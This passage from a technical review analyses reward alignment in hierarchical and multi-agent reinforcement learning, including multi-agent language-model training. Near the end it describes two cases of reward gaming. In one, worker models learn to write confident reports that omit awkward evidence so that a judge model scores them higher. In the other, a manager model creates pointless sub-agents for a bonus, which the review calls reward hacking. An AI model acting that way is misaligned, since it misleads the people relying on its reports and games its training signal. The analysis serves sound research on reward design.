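It also resolves the robots' dilemma. With defection as the default, a robot earns more by cooperating, whatever the other robot does. If the other robot cooperates, cooperating earns 6 − 5 = 1 and defecting earns 5 − 5 = 0. If the other robot defects, cooperating earns 5 − 2 = 3 and defecting earns 2 − 2 = 0.

The subtracted term must leave out everything the agent influences. Suppose robot A hands a parcel to robot B, which delivers it. If we remove only A's own actions from the record, B's delivery still counts in the subtracted term, and A receives no credit for the parcel. Wolpert and Tumer therefore replace the whole *effect set*, which contains every later action and state that the agent's choice could change. They do not have to simulate the day without robot A, because the altered record need not be physically possible.

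In practice, designers can only estimate the effect set. Wolpert and Tumer applied their method to simulated computer networks, where each router learned to forward packets. Their estimate ignored, among other things, how one router's choices would alter what other routers learned later, so the rewards were not exactly factored. Even so, costs were up to 32 per cent higher under a standard method that had more information about the network and sent packets along the current lowest-cost path.

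### One reward for the whole team

A system is also factored if every agent receives the global objective as its reward, but each agent can hardly tell what its own actions contributed. Suppose a warehouse has 100 robots, and each robot's return varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1. If these variations are independent, the team's total return has a standard deviation of 10. If a better choice adds 0.5 to one robot's return, that robot needs roughly 100 times as much experience to detect the improvement in the team return as in its own.

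*General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tests different rewards for agents that repeatedly choose which night of the week to visit a bar, where the benefit of a night depends on how many attend. With the global reward, the agents took 1,250 weeks to reach the best result when only one night counted, and 6,500 weeks when all seven counted equally. With difference rewards, they reached it more than 4 times as fast in the first case and more than 30 times as fast in the second. A badly chosen individual reward gave every agent a reason to attend the same night, and the collective result got worse as they learned.

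A difference reward removes much, but usually not all, of the noise from other agents. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a system generally cannot be factored and also give every agent a reward that depends only on its own action.

Marzi and colleagues encountered the problem of a shared reward in SMACv2, a set of battles from the game StarCraft II. They used three maps, with six units fighting five opponents, and a two-level hierarchy whose manager sent goals every five steps. All units receive the same reward at each step, so goals sent at the same time have the same long-term return, and the manager has to infer which of them helped.

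Over four runs per map, HiMPPO won more often than the other methods that pass messages between agents, but two simpler methods without a hierarchy, independent PPO and multi-agent PPO, did best. Marzi and colleagues point out that messages add little because each unit already observes its allies' features. They also did not tune any settings for this game. The experiment is consistent with shared rewards hurting HiMPo, but it does not measure by how much.

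*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) estimates each agent's contribution from a shared reward when agents act one after another. An agent's credit is the change in expected team reward from just before its action to just after it. If robot A's choice raises the expectation from 6 to 8 and robot B's then lowers it to 7, their credits are +2 and −1. The credits add up to the overall change from 6 to 7 because the intermediate value of 8 cancels, as in the proofs for levels. Robot A's credit includes its influence on what B does next.

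To calculate these expectations without rerunning the task, Deshmukh and colleagues fit a model in which each agent's action adds a fixed amount to the team reward. They then sample how the later agents would probably have responded. In a simple one-round test with 16 agents, the mean squared error of the credits was 30 times lower than when every agent received the shared reward. An additive model cannot represent an action that is valuable only when combined with another agent's, so for such tasks they add terms for pairs of agents.

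### When individual maxima form a joint maximum

Factored rewards can still leave a team stuck. Suppose robots A and B have to decide what to do about a heavy crate:

| | B lifts | B sweeps | B waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lifts | 6 | −12 | −12 |
| A sweeps | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| A waits | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If both robots are sweeping and one starts to lift the crate alone, the team return falls from 0 to −12. A difference reward correctly discourages this, so the robots never lift the crate together.

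Another family of methods aims directly at the joint maximum. During training, these methods learn a joint value Q, the expected team return for every combination of actions, and an individual value Qᵢ for each agent. Afterwards, each agent picks the action with its own highest Qᵢ, without consulting the others. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, call the requirement for this to work the individual-global-max condition:

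the best joint action under Q = the combination of each agent's best action under its own Qᵢ

The condition holds if Q is the sum of the individual values. *QMIX* (2018) generalises this by combining the individual values through a monotonic neural network, so raising any Qᵢ never lowers the output. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a short proof that the condition still holds. Because the output never falls when an input rises, it is highest when every input is at its maximum, and each agent can maximise its own input separately.

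This guarantee concerns the values that the network has learned, which may be wrong. In the crate example, whether lifting is better than sweeping depends on what the other robot does, and a monotonic network cannot represent that. It has to choose a single ranking for each robot. If all nine combinations are equally common in the data, the best approximations for the two natural rankings are:

| Ranking for each robot | Value of lifting together | Value when one lifts alone | Value when nobody lifts | Sum of squared errors |
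|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting is worst | −8.4 | −8.4 | 0 | 259 |
| Lifting is best | 6 | −6 | −6 | 288 |

The approximation that ranks lifting last has the smaller error, so training for accuracy selects it. The robots then leave the crate alone and earn 0 instead of 6. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same failure for an idealised QMIX that always finds the approximation with the smallest error.

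Some individual values do lead to the right choice. If each robot assigns 3 to lifting and 0 to everything else, both will lift. Son and colleagues' method, QTRAN, is designed to find such values. Their sum must equal the true joint value for the best combination, here 3 + 3 = 6. For every other combination, the sum only has to be at least as high as the true value. In a similar one-step game, QTRAN found the best joint action, while QMIX and a method that adds up individual values did not.

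The individual-global-max condition is a version of "same optimum" for a whole team, in which the actions that maximize each agent's own value together maximize the team's value. It does not guarantee that a small improvement in one agent's value improves the team's return. Factoredness does guarantee this, but it does not guarantee that the agents will reach the joint optimum.

### HAVEN: two mixing networks and an advantage

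*HAVEN* combines QMIX-style networks with HAAR's advantage reward. Every agent has an upper-level policy, which chooses one of eight instructions every three steps, and a lower-level policy, which carries out the instruction. Each level has its own network to combine the agents' values. The lower level's reward is the environment's reward, which is the same for all agents, plus a share of the upper level's advantage. The networks are meant to coordinate the agents, and the advantage reward is meant to coordinate the two levels.

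When the lower level changes and the upper level stays fixed, Xu and colleagues derive

J_lower ≈ J_global(old) + [1 + (1 − γᵏ)/(k(1 − γ))] · Δ,

where Δ is the gain in the global objective and k the number of steps per instruction. With their settings of γ = 0.99 and k = 3, the factor in front of Δ is 1.99. It is close to 2 for the same reason as in HiMPo, and the derivation needs the same approximations.

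The proof treats all the lower-level policies as one joint policy, so it doesn't require identical agents. But it only shows that the lower level has a suitable objective. The agents' ability to find the policy that maximises this objective depends on the mixing networks, which can give wrong estimates for tasks like the crate. Xu and colleagues also conclude that the scheme avoids the instability of training both levels at once, although their derivation holds one level fixed.

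HAVEN learns from stored experience, so it recalculates the advantage with the latest value function each time it reuses a record. Xu and colleagues first tried defining the advantage as the value of the chosen instructions minus the value of the best ones. This did not work well, which they attribute to poor estimates for instructions that are not the best. Another reason may be that this difference, like the expected advantage in HAAR's definition, does not depend on how well the lower level carries out the instructions. They instead adopted a version built from the one-step residual.

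In an earlier set of StarCraft II battles, *HAVEN* reports clearly higher win rates than QMIX alone over five runs, with the largest gains in difficult battles. It also improved on its base method in all four football tasks, whether that method was QMIX or simple addition of individual values. These comparisons test the whole design, so they do not isolate the benefit of the advantage reward.

Performance tended to fall as k increased, especially in one of the hardest battles. Xu and colleagues think this confirms that k must not be large, as the proof assumes. But a larger k also makes instructions slower to reflect events in the battle, which could lower the win rate even if the approximation were perfect.

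### Workers who change supervisor

The proofs so far assume that each worker keeps the same sub-manager. In the grid exploration task, however, Marzi and colleagues divide the map into four quarters with one sub-manager each, and a robot changes sub-managers when it crosses a boundary.

This makes the sub-manager's advantage harder to calculate. The calculation requires the sub-manager's value for the robot at the end of a goal, which depends on what the sub-manager observes about that robot. If the robot has moved from the north to the south by then, the north sub-manager no longer observes it. Marzi and colleagues therefore call defining future rewards in a changing hierarchy "an ill-posed problem".

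Even if the north sub-manager could guess the value of the robot's position after the move, the terms in the proof would not cancel. Suppose it guesses 20, while the south sub-manager estimates 30. Without discounting, the residual before the move ends with +20 and the next one starts with −30. The remaining −10 would penalise the robot for the move only because the south sub-manager's estimate is higher.

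HiMPo instead uses the value of whichever sub-manager is supervising the robot. In the example, the +30 is then cancelled by a following −30. Marzi and colleagues justify this by assuming that the sub-managers cooperate, so one can benefit from a robot's prospects under another.

The rest of the proof keeps the hierarchy fixed as it was at the first step. If a robot starts in the north, the proof counts its whole episode toward the north sub-manager's group, including parcels or grid cells that it reaches much later under the south sub-manager's goals. Marzi and colleagues argue that the return is a single number that does not show changes of supervisor, so the manager can only learn which goals are good for the current grouping. Because the theorem assumes a fixed hierarchy and the robots' actual hierarchy changes during the episode, it does not guarantee that a robot changes supervisor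 at the right time.

The experiment described earlier, in which early cut-offs for the values of later sub-managers did better than late ones, was designed for this case. Marzi and colleagues tried two schedules in it. One spreads a change of supervisor over all the steps of a goal, and the other applies the change only at the last step. The main experiments use the last-step schedule with a cut-off after one step.

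They also compared the changing hierarchy with two simpler ones. In the static version, each robot keeps its first sub-manager for the whole episode. In the two-level version, all robots report directly to the manager. The figures are average returns over six runs, with standard deviations:

| Hierarchy | 3 robots | 5 robots | 7 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels, changing | 66 ± 4 | 102 ± 9 | 121 ± 16 |
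| Three levels, static | 51 ± 8 | 80 ± 9 | 82 ± 9 |
| Two levels | 59 ± 9 | 78 ± 14 | 96 ± 7 |

The changing hierarchy did best for every team size. It led the two-level hierarchy by only 7 points with three robots, less than twice the standard error of the difference, but by 24 points with five robots and 25 with seven, about three and a half times the standard error. With seven robots, the two-level hierarchy beat the one with outdated groups by 14 points, three times the standard error, although Marzi and colleagues describe those two as performing alike. An extra level with outdated groups may therefore be worse than no extra level.

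A static hierarchy is at a disadvantage in this task because a sub-manager for the north may end up directing robots that have all moved south, and its goals have to suit robots anywhere on the map. The two-level version avoids this but also changes the workers' rewards, which now come directly from the manager's advantage. The comparison supports matching the groups to the robots' current positions. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the static hierarchy fits the proof's assumption of fixed groups but did worse than the changing one at every team size.

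## Do the experiments show that alignment is what helps?

HiMPPO, whose rewards come with a proof of alignment, outperformed most of the methods that Marzi and colleagues compared it with. But we can't credit the results to alignment alone, because when they changed only the rewards, versions that their proof would also count as aligned scored very differently.

### The two benchmarks

The foraging game is called Level-Based Foraging with Survival. Marzi and colleagues adapted it from an existing game by letting agents deliver food to a landmark in the middle of the map. Ten agents can either eat food or deliver it to prolong the episode. Half of the food items need only one agent to pick them up, and the other half need at least two working together. Each agent can carry one item at a time and may eat it on the way. Delivering food is risky because the other agents may use the extra time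 to eat while the delivering agent carries food.

The easy map has 9 by 9 squares and 8 food items, the medium map 12 by 12 and 10, and the hard map 15 by 15 and 12, so food is about half as dense on the hard map as on the easy one. In the comparisons with other methods, HiMPPO used two levels with a new goal every five steps, and each method had eight runs per map.

The second benchmark, VMAS Sampling, is the three-level grid exploration task with three, five or seven robots. Each cell has a reward that depends on a hidden map with three peaks. The first visit to a cell earns its reward immediately, so the robots don't face the foraging agents' choice between eating now and having more time later.

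### HiMPPO and methods without levels

The main comparison was with three methods that have no levels. In independent PPO, each agent learns by itself, and in multi-agent PPO, the agents pool information during training. In GPPO, agents also exchange messages with their neighbours.

On the easy foraging map, all four methods reached high returns, and the two that pass messages (HiMPPO and GPPO) needed less experience. On the hard map, only HiMPPO learned to prolong the episode, while agents trained with the other three methods learned to eat for their own immediate benefit. In a further comparison of message-passing methods, MAGIC agents also learned to eat for immediate benefit on every map, while DGN matched HiMPPO on the easy one. In VMAS Sampling, HiMPPO did better than the three main baselines, most clearly with larger teams. In the StarCraft battles, simpler methods did better than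 HiMPPO.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the rewards, because HiMPPO also differs from the baselines in its goals, its time scales and how information travels between agents. Marzi and colleagues tested the last difference in VMAS Sampling by giving GPPO several fixed communication networks, including one that connects every robot to every other. These versions had access to the same information overall as HiMPPO. HiMPPO still did better with larger teams, so access to more information is not enough to explain its lead.

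Hierarchies may help because they improve exploration, rather than because their levels are aligned. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot that hierarchical methods could solve but on which non-hierarchical methods made little progress. They let a hierarchical agent collect experience and trained a non-hierarchical agent on the same experience. In three of the four tasks, the non-hierarchical agent did about as well as the hierarchical one, as long as it learned from rewards added up over a few steps. The hierarchy had therefore helped mostly by collecting better experience. They then gave non-hierarchical agents two exploration strategies modelled on hierarchies, and these agents also became competitive.

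The same could be true of foraging. To make a delivery, an agent must pick up food, carry it to the landmark and release it there. An agent that makes a new random choice at every step will rarely do this. HiMPPO's manager adds randomness to its goals and holds each goal for five steps, so an agent can try a different course for a while. Training an agent without levels on HiMPPO's experience would show how much this matters, but nobody has done so.

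### Changing only the rewards

A better test of the rewards keeps the hierarchy and changes only the rewards. HAAR's experiments did not include a worker trained only on the environment's reward, but Marzi and colleagues included one in their experiments on HiMPPO. In the normal two-level version of HiMPPO, a worker receives only its share of the manager's advantage. One variant adds the environment's reward to this share, and another replaces the share with the environment's reward. The manager's reward stays the same in both variants.

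According to the proof's approximations, all three versions are aligned. Let Δ again be the gain in the global objective when the workers' policy changes. For goals that last five steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the share of the advantage gives workers an objective of about 0.98·Δ plus a constant. The environment's reward gives them their own expected return, which the proof treats as J_global(old) + Δ. Paying both adds the two together. The slope is positive in every case:

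| Workers' reward | Slope of the workers' objective | Average return on the hard map |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the manager's advantage (HiMPPO) | 0.98 | 1168 |
| The same share plus the environment's reward | 1.98 | 381 |
| The environment's reward only | 1 | 375 |

HiMPPO scored about three times as high as either variant. The variants' scores are almost equal, which suggests that both settled on the same strategy, probably eating everything at once. Episodes can last up to five times as long if agents deliver enough food, so a threefold difference in return is plausible.

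On the easy map, the order was reversed, and the variant with both rewards outscored HiMPPO by 1682 to 1467. The slopes do not depend on the map, so they cannot account for the reversal. In VMAS Sampling, giving workers the environment's reward, alone or in addition to the advantage, made little difference.

A third variant, which the researchers tested in VMAS Sampling, removes the workers' own rewards from the sub-managers' reward and leaves only the share of the manager's advantage. Returns fell by about half (the figures after ± are standard deviations over six runs):

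| Robots | HiMPPO | Without the workers' own rewards | Share of HiMPPO's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 ± 4 | 33 | 50% |
| 5 | 102 ± 9 | 52 | 51% |
| 7 | 121 ± 16 | 67 | 55% |

The drop is several times as large as HiMPPO's variation between runs, yet in theory this variant is at least as well aligned as the original. Its sub-managers' objective is about 0.995·Δ plus a constant, and matching the discount factors would make that relation exact. The original also includes the workers' own rewards, which doubled the return even though they would leave a small error with matched discount factors.

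Marzi and colleagues take these experiments as support for their reward scheme, since the workers did not need the environment's reward and often learned from less experience. They do support it as a practical design, but the kind of alignment that the theorems establish cannot explain the results, because the theorems apply equally to versions that failed.

### How clearly a reward shows what helped

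An aligned reward, such as the shared team reward, may be hard to learn from. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* therefore treats alignment and learnability as separate properties. A reward is more learnable the more it depends on the agent's own move rather than the moves of others.

In the one-round test by Deshmukh and colleagues, estimating individual credit for ten agents led to 18 per cent lower regret than giving every agent the team's reward. (Regret is the reward lost during training by not acting in the best way.)

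Without the workers' own rewards, the sub-managers in VMAS Sampling also had to learn from a shared reward. Suppose an area contains robots A and B, and each receives two goals while the manager's goal lasts. A's first goal leads it to cells worth 4, and the other three goals lead to nothing. The mean reward in the area is 2. If the manager's values stay the same, and ignoring discounting, its advantage is also 2, and half of that goes to each sub-manager decision. The rewards for the four goals are then:

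| Goal | Share of the advantage | With the worker's own reward added |
|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1 | 5 |
| A, second | 1 | 1 |
| B, first | 1 | 1 |
| B, second | 1 | 1 |

Using the advantage alone, the sub-manager would need much more experience to tell the useful goal from the other three. Useful goals raise the advantage more often, but the difference would emerge only over many episodes.

The scores are weak evidence that confusion between successive goals matters more than confusion between robots. If robots start at random in one of four areas, each initially shares its area with an average of 0.5 others in a team of three and 1.5 in a team of seven, so confusion between robots should hurt larger teams more. Teams of every size lost about half their score, which fits better with confusion between successive goals, since every team had two goals per interval. The evidence is weak because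 robots move between areas and the sub-managers in this variant also depend more on the manager's value estimates, which may be wrong.

Learnability could matter in foraging too. Delivering food immediately increases the time left in the episode, which raises a well-trained manager's value. The agent receives its share of that increase within the same five-step block, whereas an agent rewarded only by the environment has to wait until the extra time brings in food, perhaps 100 steps later. However, PPO gives each worker its own value function, which can also learn that more time is valuable, so it is less clear why training on the environment's reward alone should fail so completely. It is also odd that adding the environment's reward to the advantage did so much harm, since the worker still received all the information in the advantage.

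### The manager's longer horizon

Another possible explanation, which Marzi and colleagues do not discuss, is that HiMPPO learned to deliver food because its manager gave more weight to the distant future. Because they used a discount factor of 0.99 throughout, the manager has an effective horizon of about 500 time steps in foraging, compared with about 100 for methods without levels.

The timing of the benefit makes this important. The ten extra steps for each unit of delivered food come at the *end* of the episode. At the start, when 100 steps remain, these are steps 100 to 109. Suppose an agent earns an average of r per step. To an agent without levels, the ten extra steps are worth

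0.99¹⁰⁰·(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹)·r = 3.5·r.

The manager discounts once per block of five steps, and the extra steps fill blocks 20 and 21, so it values them at

5·(0.99²⁰ + 0.99²¹)·r = 8.1·r.

Eating the unit of food instead earns 1 immediately. An agent without levels therefore gains from delivering only if r is above 1/3.5, or about 0.29. With accurate values, HiMPPO's manager favours delivery if r is above 1/8.1, or about 0.12, and its advantage gives the workers the same incentive.

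The same calculation applies to the variants. Workers who receive only the environment's reward have the same threshold as agents without levels. Workers who receive both rewards earn 1 directly and 0.98 through the advantage for eating, and 3.5·r directly and 0.98·8.1·r through the advantage for delivering. Delivering is better for them if r is above 1.98/11.5, or 0.17.

| Method | Delivery pays if r is above |
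|---|---|
| HiMPPO | 0.12 |
| HiMPPO with the environment's reward added for workers | 0.17 |
| HiMPPO with only the environment's reward for workers | 0.29 |
| Methods without levels | 0.29 |

If r were between 0.12 and 0.17 on the hard map, only HiMPPO's workers would benefit from delivering, which matches the results. On the easy map, where food is denser, r could be above all the thresholds, so workers would benefit from delivering under every method. The horizon also mattered little in VMAS Sampling, as we would expect in a task without delayed benefits. In the trial of different goal intervals, setting a new goal every two steps hurt performance on the hard map, which fits too, because that interval raises the manager's threshold to 0.17.

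A serious objection is that agents in this game can observe how much time is left, so a short-sighted agent can wait until 20 steps remain before delivering. An extra step is then 20 steps away, and the agent gives it a weight of 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, about the same as the manager gives it from 100 steps away. The agent could therefore still extend the episode by delivering late, although it would have to discover a more complicated strategy, and on the larger map it might run out of time before reaching the landmark. The shorter horizon thus weakens the incentive to deliver but does not remove it.

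If the horizon turns out to be the cause, alignment matters, but in a stricter sense than the theorems use. The workers rewarded by the environment would then be misaligned with the manager's objective, because they would eat food when delivering it would better serve that objective. They would count as aligned in the proof only because it treats a discount of 0.99 per step and one of 0.99 per five steps as practically the same. The horizon cannot explain the failure in VMAS Sampling, where the sub-managers that lost their workers' rewards still received the manager's advantage, with its horizon of 1,000 steps.

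A simple test would be to run the methods without levels at a discount factor of 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998. This would give them the same effective horizon (500 steps) and threshold (0.12) as HiMPPO. If they learned to deliver food on the hard map, most of HiMPPO's lead there would come from its longer horizon. If they still failed, this could be because a long horizon is hard to learn without a hierarchy, so the researchers would also have to adjust the learning rate and other settings before drawing a conclusion.

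The reverse test avoids this difficulty. Lowering the manager's discount factor to 0.99⁵, or 0.951, would give HiMPPO the same 100-step horizon as the baselines. If HiMPPO still delivered food, the horizon could not be the main reason for its success. For a fair comparison, the results of both tests should include undiscounted returns and average episode length, which would also show directly whether the agents had learned to deliver.

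Eight runs for each of the three main baselines on the hard map would take a modest 192 to 360 hours of computing in total. One run of the foraging game took 8 to 15 hours on the researchers' workstations, depending on the method.

### Measuring alignment directly

The experiments on HAAR, HiMPPO and HAVEN measure the return, or a success rate that stands in for it. None of them reports how often a change that raises one level's objective also raises the global objective. Good exploration or a well-chosen horizon can produce a high return even if the levels' objectives often conflict, and slow learning can keep the return low even if the levels are perfectly aligned.

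Researchers could measure the agreement as follows:

1. Stop training at some point and save the policies and value functions of all levels.
2. Choose one level and make, say, 100 small changes to its policy, some random and some taken from real training updates.
3. For each change, run many new episodes with the other levels fixed, and estimate the change in both J_level and J_global. Calculate the level's rewards with the saved value functions throughout.
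4. Count how often the two changes have the same sign, leaving out those too small to distinguish from chance.
5. Repeat this for each level and at several stages of training.

An aligned level would score close to 100 per cent, and a level whose reward was unrelated to the global objective would score about 50 per cent. J_global has to use the manager's discounting to match the objective in the theorems. Repeating the count with the usual return would show how much the choice of discounting matters.

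Step 3 needs a lot of data. Suppose a change raises the return by 5, while the return of a single episode has a standard deviation of 50. With 800 episodes for each policy, the standard error of the difference is √(2·50²/800) = 2.5, so the effect is only twice its standard error. Testing 100 changes and the original policy would therefore take 80,800 episodes. Starting the old and new policies from the same random situations could reduce this number, because some of the randomness would cancel out. The episodes are needed only for evaluation, so researchers could run them in parallel.

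Researchers could also use the same records to measure how learnable each reward is. They would split the episodes into batches of the size used in training, calculate the policy update from each batch and compare the results. If the updates point in nearly the same direction, the reward gives a clear signal. If they vary widely around the correct average, the reward is aligned but hard to learn from. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* defines learnability similarly, by comparing the effect of an agent's own behaviour on its reward (the signal) with the effect of other agents' behaviour (the noise).

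Taking these two measurements on the three versions of foraging would separate the explanations. If the versions agreed with the global objective equally often but differed in the consistency of their updates, learnability would be the better explanation. If the workers rewarded by the environment often improved their own objective while lowering J_global, the difference in horizon would be more likely. If the versions scored alike on both measures when tested on the same policies, exploration would remain a possible explanation, since they could still have collected different experience during training.

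### Independent evidence

No independent group appears to have published a replication of HiMPPO's results. The same team designed both the method and this version of the foraging game, and tuned every method, including the baselines, on the game's medium map before using the same settings elsewhere. This tuning does not make the comparison unfair, but a game built to require both planning and coordination is a favourable test for a hierarchy. Another group might not have used a single discount factor for all methods.

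## Do the guarantees apply to language models that direct other models?

Some AI systems answer a difficult question by dividing it among several language models. One model, the manager, writes subtasks such as "find the company's revenue in 2019". Other models, called workers or sub-agents, search the web or run programs and send back reports, which the manager uses to write the final answer. In these systems, a goal is a written instruction, and a worker's actions are the tokens (words or parts of words) it writes, including its calls to search engines and other tools.

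Nobody appears to have proved that the levels are aligned in a system where language models direct other models and each level has its own reward. The proofs for HAAR and HiMPo do not directly apply, because most of these systems lack features the proofs rely on, such as a value function for the manager. Some do not have separate rewards for each level, which removes much of the problem.

### Rewarding an utterance with its advantage

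The language-model method closest to HAAR is *ArCHer* (2024), which trains a model to interact over several turns. Its upper level is a critic, a network that estimates how good a whole utterance is for the rest of the interaction. Its lower level is the policy, which writes each utterance token by token and receives an estimate of the utterance's advantage at the end.

In HAAR, an expected advantage would not reflect how well the worker carried out its goal. Here the upper level's action is the finished utterance, which the lower level wrote, so a better utterance has a higher expected advantage. But each utterance is rewarded only with its own advantage, so the critic's errors do not cancel over the interaction, whereas in HAAR they cancel when the discount factors match. If the critic's estimates are too high for long answers, the policy will learn to write long answers until those estimates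 improve.

ArCHer has no manager that sends goals, so it is a two-level method for a single language model. Most systems in which one model directs others don't use a critic.

### A group of attempts instead of a value function

These systems commonly use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close relative. The system attempts the same question several times, and each attempt is scored against the others:

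advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token in a correct attempt receives +1.73 and every token in a wrong one receives −0.58.

The group's mean reward estimates V(s₀), the value of the starting state. In the telescoping sum without discounting, the residuals of all the manager's decisions add up to the final reward minus V(s₀). GRPO therefore estimates the total of the residuals, but it cannot divide that total among the subtasks. It also does not discount, so later rewards have the same weight at every level. This avoids the main weakness of the earlier proofs, which was that the levels could weight later rewards differently.

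Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a different error. Suppose half the training questions are hard, with a success rate of one in eight, and the other half are easier, with a success rate of one in two. The standard deviations are 0.33 and 0.5. A change in the policy raises success by 10 percentage points on the hard questions and lowers it by 12 on the easier ones, so average success falls by 1 point. After the division, the gain counts as 0.10/0.33 = 0.30 and the loss as 0.12/0.5 = 0.24, so training reinforces the change. Training can therefore move a model away from the highest average success even when the model is rewarded only for correct final answers.

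### One outcome reward for every role

*Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MATPO, a method that copies the manager's advantage to every worker the manager used. A single model with 14 billion parameters fills both roles, and a prompt sets which one it plays. An attempt's reward is 0.9 for a correct final answer plus up to 0.1 for well-formed tool calls.

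They derive this rule from the global objective. The probability of a whole attempt is a product of the probabilities of everything the manager wrote, everything the workers wrote and every response from a tool. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the tools' terms drop out because they do not depend on the model. This leaves

slope of J_global = E[reward · (sum of the slopes of log-probability for all the manager's and workers' tokens)].

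Each token is weighted by the reward of the whole attempt, whichever model wrote it. Every level therefore trains on J_global, as in the option-critic, and is aligned except for the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

Mo and colleagues compared MATPO with the same model trained to do all the work as a single agent. The figures are percentages of correct answers on three sets of research questions:

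| Test | MATPO | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA-text | 42.60 | 32.16 |
| WebWalkerQA | 33.00 | 30.14 |
| FRAMES | 63.64 | 56.22 |

GAIA-text has only 103 questions, so the largest difference is about eleven questions. Mo and colleagues also found that workers did substantially better when their prompt repeated the user's original question. Under Dayan and Hinton's information hiding, the workers would not have seen that question.

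As with any shared reward, a worker that finds the right figure receives the same −0.58 as one that returns a false figure if the final answer is wrong. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, studied this problem in small models. In one of their workflows, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers each write a solution and a synthesizer writes the final answer. All of them receive the outcome reward. Accuracy on mathematics problems, with a separately trained policy for each type of role, was as follows:

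| Parameters | Workflow before training | Workflow after training | One model trained and tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.0% | 36.0% | 31.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 32.1% | 55.5% | 49.9% |
| 4 billion | 54.8% | 68.0% | 66.6% |

The trained workflow did best at every size. But when Zeng and colleagues put the model trained alone in every role, the resulting workflow matched or beat the one whose roles had trained together. The lead in the table therefore came from several attempts and a final check, not from better training of the roles. The same may be true of MATPO's results, because Mo and colleagues changed the structure and the training at the same time.

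The workers' own solutions were also correct less often than those of the model trained alone. One reason is that wrong solutions earned a reward whenever the final answer was right. This cannot be the only reason, because Zeng and colleagues rewarded each solver for its own answer in a similar workflow, and the solvers still did worse than a model trained alone. Zeng and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so small differences in these figures mean little.

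### A reward for the subtask

The alternative is to reward a worker partly for its own report. Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, do this in M-GRPO, which trains the manager and the worker as two separate models. If the output has a valid format, the rewards are:

manager's reward = 0.1 + 0.9 · (correctness of the final answer)

worker's reward = 0.1 + 0.4 · (correctness of the final answer) + 0.5 · (a judge's score for the report)

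The judge is another language model. Output in an invalid format earns nothing.

The worker's reward is aligned only if reports that the judge scores highly also lead to correct answers. Suppose a worker learns to write confident, well-organised reports that leave out awkward evidence, which raises the judge's average score by 0.2 but lowers the share of correct final answers by 0.2. The worker's reward changes by 0.5·0.2 − 0.4·0.2 = +0.02, so training reinforces the change. With these weights, the worker's reward increases whenever the judge's score rises by more than 0.8 times the fall in accuracy.

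Hong and colleagues call the balance between the weights of 0.4 and 0.5 "crucial". They say that too much weight on local quality lets workers optimise for scores that do not help the final answer, while too much weight on the outcome makes the training signal noisy. Their experiments vary which models learn and how the training batches are built, but not these weights, so the claim rests on their judgement.

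*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) goes further towards local rewards. Its agents can create sub-agents, which can create their own. Each agent earns a reward for solving the task it received, plus a weighted bonus when its sub-agents solve theirs. These rewards are again meant to give the lower agents something to learn from before the top-level task succeeds. As under Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding, an agent low in the tree can earn its full reward for a subtask that contributes nothing to the original question.

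Other designs try to estimate each worker's contribution to the outcome. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses the Shapley value, the average amount an agent adds to the result over all the orders in which agents could join the team. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a judge assesses whether each report contributed to the final answer, and a worker whose contribution is unclear keeps only the outcome reward. Both methods resemble Wolpert and Tumer's difference reward, but the proof for that reward requires the actual difference an agent makes, and a judge only estimates it.

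### Frozen workers

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes a manager that can create many sub-agents and run them in parallel. The sub-agents are copies of earlier versions of the model, and their parameters stay frozen while the manager learns, so Moonshot did not have to decide how to reward the sub-agents. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, K2.5 is the only public industrial system in its collection whose developers explicitly disclose that they trained the manager by reinforcement learning.

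The manager's reward has three parts:

manager's reward = λ₁ · (reward for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ · (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

Moonshot added the first term because the manager tended to do everything itself, which the report calls "serial collapse". But the manager could increase its reward from this term, without improving the result, by creating many sub-agents that didn't meaningfully divide the task. The report calls this "spurious parallelism" and classes it as reward hacking. The second term is meant to prevent it.

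Invented figures show how far the remedy goes. Let λ₁ and λ₂ both be 0.2, and let the reward for creating sub-agents be 1 if the manager creates many and 0 if it creates none:

| Manager's behaviour | Quality of the result | With λ₁ only | With λ₁ and λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sets many impossible subtasks | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sets many trivial subtasks | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
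| Divides the task well, and 90% of subtasks finish | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.03 |

The best behaviour is the same in every column, so the manager's reward has the same optimum as the global objective. However, a manager that works alone can increase its reward by setting pointless subtasks, which does not improve the global objective. The second term rewards useful subtasks more than impossible ones, but it rewards trivial subtasks just as much as useful ones. These bonuses are not potential-based shaping, so the guarantee in Ng and colleagues' theorem does not cover them.

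Moonshot therefore lowers λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. Once they reach zero, the manager is trained only on the quality of the result and is aligned. If it has learned a bad behaviour by then, the reward now favours dropping it, though the manager may still not learn the best behaviour.

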